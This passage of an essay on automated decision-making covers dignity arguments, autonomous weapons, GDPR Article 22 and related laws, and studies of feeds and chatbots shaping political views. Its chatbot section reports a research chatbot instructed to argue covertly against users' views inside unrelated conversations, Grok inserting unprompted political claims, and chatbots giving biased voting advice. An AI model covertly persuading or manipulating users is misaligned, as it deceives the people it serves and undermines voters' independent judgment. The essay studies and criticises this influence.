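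Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would reject this reasoning altogether. They base their case for human decisions on duty, which is supposed to hold even if machines become better by every measure of results. Many people think this way about trials, and few would replace a jury for a slight gain in accuracy. But it is hard to treat the duty as absolute. If officials were wrong in 50 cases and the machine in 8, insisting on officials would subject 42 more people to wrong decisions for the sake of a principle that most of them would gladly give up.

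A more practical defence of human decisions is that people may be able to get an official's mistakes corrected. If appeals corrected a third of the officials' 12 errors and none of the machine's 8, both would be left with 8. One response is to allow appeals against the machine too. The officials might also be preferable if their mistakes affected many different groups while the machine's always affected the same one.

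The four extra errors therefore seem hard to justify for housing assistance. Applicants mainly need the right answer, and an appeal can provide most of what dignity is said to require. The case for a human decision is stronger for a criminal conviction, which condemns someone as well as locking them up. Huq allows that a machine may be unsuited to a decision whose main purpose is to assign blame. A machine's verdict is only a finding that the defendant meets certain conditions, not condemnation from fellow citizens that the defendant can resent or accept.

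Communities sometimes choose the less accurate method. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective program that predicted which water pipes were defective. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found far fewer bad pipes for its effort, according to Huq.

### What people choose

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch asked Americans whether they would rather have a person or an algorithm decide about them. Each participant read about one decision: whether they would get a bank loan, a place in a trial of a promising treatment, a fine for rolling through a stop sign, or a coffee shop's gift card. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a human or an algorithm, told them how the two compared, and then let them stay or switch.

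Of 3,971 responses, 52.2% chose the algorithm over the human. People chose it most often for the loan (58.4%) and the gift card (56.4%), about half the time for the medical trial (50.3%), and least often for the traffic fine (44.0%). When people didn't know how accurate the algorithm or the human was, and the two didn't differ in any other way, 65% chose the human.

That preference was easy to change. The odds of choosing the algorithm were about 2.6 times as high when it offered a better deal, such as a fine of $200 instead of the human's $300. Participants also tended to keep the option the survey had assigned them by default. Starting with the algorithm multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.8, a larger effect than that of the better deal. An agency could therefore produce a majority for either option by changing the default.

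The algorithm in the survey was sometimes cheaper or faster than the human but never more expensive or slower. The 52.2% figure would probably have been lower if the human had had those advantages half the time. The participants were also people who do small paid tasks online, and they may be unusually comfortable with software. Even so, more than twenty of those whom the survey software rejected for failing an attention check wrote to the researchers to ask for a human to overrule it.

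The survey left out prison sentences, and other research suggests that people are warier of algorithms making moral decisions. Dietvorst and Bartels (2021), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs Because of Algorithms' Consequentialist Decision Strategies*, found that people expect algorithms to maximize some measured result, and dislike this when a decision involves a moral trade-off. They also objected to human employees whom a company had trained to decide the same way. This suggests that people objected more to the method than to the machine, and that an official who simply follows a formula wouldn't satisfy them.

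People also tend to regard human judges as fairer than AI ones, which researchers call the human-AI fairness gap, Lat notes in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*. Bambauer and Risch cite experiments by Chen and colleagues, who found ways to close the gap.

Respecting people's ability to choose includes taking these preferences into account. The preferences can't establish what an institution owes the people it judges, because someone may accept worse treatment in exchange for a smaller fine. But they do count against a simple version of the dignity argument, which holds that a machine's decision insults everybody, because many participants apparently didn't feel insulted, at least when little was at stake.

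### Killing in war

An autonomous weapon can identify a target and attack it with little or no human oversight. Someone it kills by mistake can't appeal, and no later act of mercy can help. The answer that worked for housing, where a machine could decide first as long as a person could put things right afterwards, therefore doesn't work here. If a person is to consider the target's situation, take responsibility or hold fire, they have to do so before the weapon strikes.

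The other arguments also apply, though less evenly. Deciding whether a man by the road is a fighter or a farmer requires evidence about that man, since a guess from his age and location would be like the laptop owner's guess about the screen. Soldiers who face each other also share the danger, which is a grim kind of role reversal. A drone pilot thousands of miles away shares little of that danger, so the argument also counts against some weapons that people control.

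A human decision isn't enough to protect dignity, either. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of a law that would have let a minister order a hijacked plane to be shot down in certain circumstances. Huq quotes the court's objection to treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights.

The hardest objection is again about errors. If officers wrongly kill civilians in 12 of 100 strikes and a machine does so in 8, insisting that officers decide means civilians are wrongly killed in four more strikes per 100, and it's difficult to tell their families that dignity required it.

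But the comparison assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, makes an exception here because a human role slows the use of force. He thinks there might be an obligation to keep people involved if doing so reduced the number of lethal drone strikes without seriously harming the war effort. Suppose automatic weapons make attacking so easy that an army carries out 200 strikes instead of 100. At 8 errors per 100, it makes 16 wrongful strikes, compared with 12 under the officers. The machine's greater accuracy reduces wrongful strikes only if the army carries out fewer than 150 strikes. Nobody knows how much automation would increase the number, so this is only a reason for caution.

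Governments are still far from agreeing on rules for autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, UN talks in Geneva ended with a pledge to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The talks took place under a convention on conventional weapons with 128 member states, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the talks produced no firm commitment to restrain such weapons.

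Any rules will have to specify what the human does. Like any other reviewer, an officer needs time, information and the authority to say no. Ten seconds to look at each target on a screen isn't enough to find out whether a man by the road is a farmer.

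## Which decisions does the law reserve for humans?

Governments haven't agreed on what an officer must do before a weapon strikes, but European law has required humans to take part in some civilian decisions for almost fifty years. France's data protection law of January 6, 1978 prohibited courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. Under such a rule, a judge may consider a risk score but can't decide the case on the score alone.

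A European directive of 1995 extended the idea beyond the courts. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to automated decisions about them, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the rule as Article 22. The new version also mentions profiling, which means using data about a person to evaluate them or predict what they will do, such as whether they will repay a loan.

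### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies only to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and that have a legal effect or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's introductory text gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

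Software may still make such a decision alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Software may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, for these decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

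If a bank's software refuses a loan, the bank needs one of Article 22's exceptions, and the applicant can usually ask for an employee to review the decision. If an employee reads the file and refuses the loan, Article 22 doesn't apply. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, points out that human review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated and is also something the law can require. Oddly, this means an applicant can usually contest a program's refusal under Article 22, but not a hurried employee's.

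### How much must the person do?

Institutions could easily avoid the rule if any human involvement were enough. In 2017 a group of the EU's data protection authorities wrote that the involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", so a decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee simply approves every score. The group also read the article as a ban that companies must obey whether or not anyone complains. In a March 2025 draft, the Dutch authority added that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must do so when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

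The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also considers which cases a person reviews. Suppose software scores 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the 100 highest-scoring applications. The recruiter chooses everyone who gets a job, but the other 900 applicants have received a solely automated rejection. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* therefore requires a person to be involved in every candidate's case. It adds that human involvement in designing the scoring model isn't enough.

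The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Those employers didn't realise they were doing so, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

This test conflicts with what may be the best use of a reviewer's time. In the earlier example, reviewing only the 200 least certain of 1,000 cases gave better results than reviewing them all. But the other 800 people would receive solely automated decisions, which an EU company could make only under an exception. The legal test is easier to defend as a guarantee that somebody looked at each case than as a way to reduce mistakes.

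### Scores that other people rely on

Two companies can also divide a decision so that neither seems to have automated it. If a credit bureau calculates a score and a bank then refuses the loan, the bureau can argue that it only supplied a number, and the bank can argue that its own staff decided. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord receiving the score "draws strongly" on it, in which case the bureau has to comply with Article 22.

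It is hard to tell when someone draws strongly on a score. Counting how many decisions would change without the score is a better measure than counting how often the person and the score agree. They might have agreed anyway, as the Wisconsin bail judge and the risk tool usually did. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores but would have refused only 30 if its staff had seen everything except the score. The score then changed the result for at least 65 people. A bank could estimate this number by hiding the score from its staff in a random sample of cases.

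Regulators and courts have applied Article 22 to other kinds of credit check. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled against automated credit indicators in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

Someone who wants to contest a score also needs to know how the company reached it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. On February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to a regulator or a court instead of refusing to answer. That May, an Austrian court followed the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks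 to supply the information.

A general leaflet about credit scoring wouldn't meet this standard. An applicant who learns that missed payments lowered their score can reply that the payments were someone else's. But the principles a company explains don't have to be good ones. A credit agency could explain that it lowers the scores of people who move house often, and the applicant would understand the reason but still not get the loan.

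### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine for automated decisions so far. Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them, and it temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the signs of fraud included taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, and the authority found that ratings that stayed low could lead to a permanent one.

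The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to the national regulator, the CNIL, through a human rights organization. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The decision covers events from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

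The authority's reasoning follows the conditions in Article 22. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the deactivations were automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention", and significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money from rides. Even a temporary suspension counted. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. It says Uber has since stopped both violations.

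Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. The authority says software sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings, but Uber told Reuters it had never automated permanent deactivations. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* used automated systems alone to do this. This suggests it once did, though the wording may be the newspaper's. Even if Uber wins on this point, it will still have to defend the temporary suspensions.

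Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of them. But the 126 figure covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, whose number the authority hasn't published. The authority also based the fine on Uber's turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, in this case €1.78 billion, and the authority imposed a little under half of that. Uber may end up paying less. PPC Land reports that by May 2026, courts had annulled or companies were challenging close to 40% of all GDPR fines by value.

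The drivers don't receive the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to get them compensation.

According to the authority, nobody had looked at the deactivations, which made the case unusually clear. If an employee had spent ten seconds approving each one, the drivers would hardly have been better off, but the authority would have needed evidence of how that employee worked to show that the review was a token one.

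### Before the decision or after it

Newer laws differ from Article 22 mainly in when a person has to take part.

| Law | When a person must take part | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | Before the decision, unless an exception applies | May 25, 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Usually afterwards, if the affected person asks | February 5, 2026 |
| California, SB 947 | Before an employer disciplines or fires someone mainly because of software | July 1, 2027 |
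| EU, Article 14 of the AI Act | While a high-risk system is in use, with the power to override it | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for products |

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has now replaced Article 22. British institutions can let software make significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, unless the decision involves sensitive data, but they must let people make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written before Parliament passed the law, points out that the law also lets a minister define when meaningful human involvement has taken place. The article warns that the government could use this power to waive restrictions where people have no practical way to influence a new technology.

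The UK's approach resembles the one that seemed adequate for housing assistance, where a program could decide first as long as an official could correct it. But it helps only people who ask for a review. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands didn't know they had a right to human intervention. If the same were true of 1,000 British people whom software had wrongly refused credit, almost 400 wouldn't know they could ask for a review. A clear notice with every refusal would reduce that number, but some people would still lack the time or confidence to object.

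In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, and stronger protection before institutions start using a system. Karen Yeung, who coined the word "hypernudge", advised the committee. The committee objects that companies that develop AI can pass liability on to the less powerful organizations that use it. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), the committee's proposals would require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and would make institutions disclose and explain their use of AI when it significantly affects people.

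Prior approval has an advantage over appeals because it can stop a bad system before anyone has to complain. It is close to what Green proposed after finding that human oversight often fails. But these are only recommendations. The government was due to reply on November 14, 2026, but hadn't published a reply by December 1, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

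### Corroborating a dismissal

California adopted a narrower rule for employers when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a reviewer must corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The state's privacy regulator also has broader rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027.

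This rule is more specific than a general demand for meaningful review, because the reviewer has to find evidence and can't just agree with the software. As in the SCHUFA ruling, whether it applies also depends on how heavily people rely on the software, so an employer can't escape it by having a manager sign the dismissal.

SmarterArticles objects that reviewers may end up checking the software against its own numbers. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. Amazon responded to criticism by saying supervisors could override the system. But a supervisor who checks a low productivity score against idle minutes recorded by the same scanner gains very little evidence that the score is right. Talking to the worker might reveal that the scanner was broken.

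The penalties are also small. At the Amazon warehouse in Baltimore that the lawyer was writing about, roughly 300 full-time workers lost their jobs for inefficiency in just over a year. If a Californian employer broke the new law in 300 dismissals, and each counted as one violation, it would owe at most $150,000, or $500 per violation. Workers can't sue under the law, so they depend on officials to enforce it. They also learn about the software only after the employer has used it against them. An earlier bill would have required employers to tell them in advance, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025, calling its notification requirements unfocused.

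The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Crick explains that under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be aware of its limitations and of automation bias, and must be able, where appropriate, to disregard, override or stop it. An institution could meet this requirement by putting a person "on the loop", who can override the system but doesn't approve each decision.

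These rules were due to apply from August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council agreed in May to delay them until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and border control, and until August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys. The stated reason was to have technical standards ready first. Until then, a job applicant in the EU who is rejected by software has to rely on older rules, including Article 22.

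### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn the right into a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. The most important change is to the exception for contracts. At present, a strict regulator can say that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan contract because the bank could hire people to read applications. Under the Commission's wording, the bank could automate the decision even if a human could have made it, so many more loan refusals would fit the exception. Applicants could still ask for a human to intervene afterwards, so the EU's rules for contracts would be close to Britain's.

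Member state governments have resisted some of this. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that their draft of May 21, 2026 restored a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. The draft kept the point about contracts only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can influence how courts read a law but isn't binding. Barczentewicz, who preferred the Commission's wording, thinks the draft leaves too much for the European Data Protection Board to settle in its guidelines. In June the governments were still negotiating, and the European Parliament had not yet had its turn. The old Article 22 was still in force in October.

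### Why rankings fall outside

These laws do little about software that arranges the options people choose between. A website that puts one health plan at the top of a list hasn't made a solely automated decision about the shopper, because the shopper still picks the plan. PPC Land notes that choosing which advertisement someone sees also generally falls outside Article 22, because it doesn't affect the person significantly enough. Article 22 can cover personalized pricing and eligibility screening, depending on how they affect the person.

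Article 22 can therefore apply when an insurer's software refuses an applicant, but may not apply when a ranking on the same website steers that applicant towards an expensive plan. The experiments with health plans suggest that a bad ranking can cost shoppers hundreds of dollars a year.

The law treats the shopper's click as a human decision, although it wouldn't accept a similar click from an employee who approves every score. The difference makes sense because the employee decides about someone else and owes that person some care, whereas shoppers are free to be careless with their own money. But this reason is weaker if the software shows only one plan and the shopper doesn't know about the others.

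Requiring a human reviewer wouldn't solve this problem, because nobody could approve every page a large website creates, and the shopper already makes the final choice. But the shopper has no control over the goal of the ranking or which options appear. A rule requiring websites to disclose what they rank for, and to let people change it, would address this more directly. The Joint Committee's proposed ban on AI that uses "subliminal techniques" might cover some manipulative designs, but it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary list of plans sorted to earn the website the highest commission.

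## How far do feeds and chatbots shape what citizens decide?

A ranking that steers a shopper towards an expensive health plan mostly costs that shopper money, and the shopper may discover the mistake when a bill arrives. But a feed or chatbot that steers voters also affects people who use neither, and a voter who believed a false claim about a candidate may never learn that it was false.

It also matters how many companies do the steering. Suppose 10,000 campaigners each change ten votes, and each tosses a coin to decide which side to help. Most of the changes cancel out, and the typical net effect is

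10 × √10,000 = 1,000 votes.

If one company changes the same 100,000 votes in one direction, none of those changes offset each other. Real campaigners don't choose sides at random, but they work for rival parties that answer each other. When a company changes its own feed or chatbot, no rival can make an opposing change to it.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) use the episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* to introduce the subtler worry that a company could favour some arguments over others without users noticing. Political sovereignty requires citizens to decide through public reasons, and they can't examine an influence they don't know about. Experiments can measure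 how much such influence changes what people think.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments on feeds took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, people with the new feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes didn't change detectably.

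Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the fear that people hear only from their own side. For some of their 23,377 participants, they moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such sources then supplied 36.2% of what these people saw, against 53.7% for the others. After three months, the researchers found no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarization, which means hostility towards the other party. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

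These results count against the idea that a few months of a different feed transforms people's politics, but they have limits. For the median Facebook user, only 6.9% of content was political. The experiments also changed individuals' feeds while the people around them kept their usual ones. If politicians write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards anger, this affects people with either kind of feed, and comparing the two groups won't reveal it.

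Meta also altered the feed that the researchers were using for comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. For at least part of the experiment, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the newest-first feed with an unusually careful version of Facebook's algorithm.

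### Moving hostile posts on X

Researchers have since found a way to test feeds without a company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 Americans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered the posts in their feed before they saw them.

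According to the first version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for seven days moved hostile posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

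People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds the researchers left alone. In the parallel experiment, people who saw more hostile posts ended up 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate shifts of this size with about three years of change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. They measured the effect only just after the experiment ended, so the comparison doesn't show that it lasts. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true figure for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points.

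Afterwards, 74.2% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had been careful not to remove any posts, because of concerns about censorship.

### Switching X's algorithm on

The extension applied a ranking that the researchers had designed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and one that showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

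Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. But when people who had been using the algorithm switched it off, their views didn't move back.

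Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed users more posts from political activists, and people who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Those accounts still appear in a newest-first feed, so turning the algorithm off doesn't remove its influence.

This may explain why researchers found no effect in the Meta experiment. They only switched the algorithm off, and by then it may already have influenced users. The explanation isn't certain, because the people who switched the algorithm on had originally chosen to avoid it, and they may differ from other users in ways researchers couldn't measure.

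| Experiment | What the researchers changed | For how long | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Showed the newest posts first | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | Cut content from like-minded sources by a third | 3 months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Switched the algorithm on | 7 weeks | More conservative on policy and current news, by 0.12 standard deviations |
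| X, 2023 | Switched the algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| X, 2024 | Moved hostile posts down, or added more | 7 days | About 2 points warmer or colder towards the other party |

The platforms also differ, since about half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, a far larger share than on Facebook. The experiments measured different things too. Switching X's algorithm on changed opinions about current events, which are fairly easy to change, but had no detectable effect on party loyalty or hostility to the other party. The browser extension did affect hostility, probably because it targeted the posts most likely to cause it. In the group that saw fewer of these posts, it removed about 91% of them from view.

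### What a chatbot can do in a conversation

A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can answer a particular person's doubts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more and AI by about 13 points more.

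Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

Persuasion rose with the number of claims, whether or not the claims were true. Participants' sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A voter in such a conversation has no time to check the many reasons offered.

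In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6p, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3p.

Most of the change in opinion had faded by a follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even a small effect is notable so long after a 14-minute conversation, but a campaign that relied on such conversations would have to reach people repeatedly or shortly before they voted.

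### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Participants in that research had agreed to discuss politics for pay. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a chatbot could do when people used it for their own purposes, so they built one with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation, such as when someone asked about jobs or household finances.

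After eight weeks, support for a basic income of $1,500 a month had moved 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The true effect on that question could easily be zero, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a very small change. Among other participants, who used an unmodified chatbot for the same period, a single conversation at the end in which an AI openly argued against their view moved support by 21 points.

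The hidden campaign had few opportunities. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Few opportunities can't be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many of these arguments and were no more persuaded. A passing remark while someone plans a budget probably persuades much less than a sustained argument.

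The comparison between 1 and 21 points makes open persuasion look a little stronger than it is, because the researchers measured its effect immediately after the conversation. If that effect faded as much as those Hackenburg and colleagues measured, only about 3 of the 21 points would remain several months later. This is a rough guess, since the two experiments covered different subjects and countries.

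Even a single point could matter in a close election. Suppose 10 million people vote, 3 million of them use the same chatbot, and it persuades 1% of its users to switch from candidate A to candidate B. That moves 30,000 votes and changes the gap between the candidates by 60,000, or 0.6% of all votes. The chatbot would decide the election only if B won by less than that. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm opinions about it, so they expect smaller effects for well-known candidates.

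A company could try harder to sway its users, but they might notice. In the experiment, people whose chatbot had argued covertly rated it as slightly more biased than other participants rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it. But the experiment lasted only four weeks, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, and people might trust a chatbot more after years of use.

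### Asking a chatbot whom to vote for

Voters are easier to influence when they ask for advice. Before the Dutch election of October 29, 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting aids. According to its press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%.

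Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the Dutch privacy watchdog gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok the policy preferences of 1,500 invented voters and asked for the three parties that best fitted each voter. The hard-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). In effect, the chatbots sent right-leaning voters to one party and left-leaning voters to the other. Some parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

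The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may match voters to parties better. Voters also can't see how a chatbot reached its answer, and that problem is likely to last longer. A voting aid like StemWijzer asks people whether they agree with a list of policy statements and compares their answers with the parties' positions. Its makers influence the result by choosing the statements, but a voter can see which statements separated two parties and decide how much each one matters. The authority's Monique Verdier said of chatbots that "their operation is unclear and difficult to verify", The Jakarta Post (2025) reports.

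Few people seem to ask chatbots for voting advice. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. In the Netherlands, AlgoSoc found that 5.9% of people aged 55 and over were likely to use AI for political advice. The few who do ask, however, may be the ones who haven't decided how to vote.

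Chatbots can also help voters learn. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as their own internet searches did. Someone who asks what each party would do about rents, and then checks a few of the answers, is using the chatbot to find information rather than to get advice.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

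In 2019, the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Persuasion, by contrast, appeals openly to a person's ability to weigh reasons.

A chatbot informs a voter if it explains what a basic income would cost and what its supporters and opponents say, and it persuades if it openly argues for one side. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a hidden instruction made the chatbot slip its arguments into conversations about something else. Outside a study that people had agreed to join, this would be manipulation, because it takes advantage of people being less careful when they think they are only getting help with a budget.

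Open persuasion can also become manipulation. Susser and colleagues regard planting false beliefs as one way to influence someone covertly. Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour may be a fair argument if they are true. But if whoever runs the chatbot knows that many are false and that the listener can't check them, the deception is hidden even though the chatbot is openly trying to persuade.

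The definition leaves out unintended influence, which still matters. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promotes conservative posts, but they didn't show that anyone intended it to. The Dutch authority said the chatbots' bias wasn't deliberate. A chatbot that directs a voter to the wrong party has given bad advice whether or not anyone planned it, so a rule that covers only manipulation wouldn't be enough.

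### Haven't editors and parties always done this?

Newspaper editors have always decided which stories go on the front page, and parties have always told voters only what suits the party. Many papers have had rich owners with strong opinions. If that was compatible with democracy, it isn't obvious why a feed should be worse. Velez and colleagues compare the small effect of their hidden campaign to that of political advertising, which is also small. Hackenburg and colleagues write that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so an accurate chatbot could be an improvement.

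The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that selecting what voters see is wrong in itself, since nobody can read everything and somebody has to select. But a newspaper prints the same front page for all its readers, so its rivals can read and criticize it, while no outsider can see what millions of separate feeds or private chatbot conversations contain. Readers also usually know which party a newspaper favours, and people can see from a canvasser's badge which side the canvasser is on.

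The old broadcast system also had more people who could refuse. Montesinos had to win over several Peruvian broadcasters, and any of their employees could have revealed the arrangement. A company that wanted its chatbot to favour a candidate would only need to change one set of instructions.

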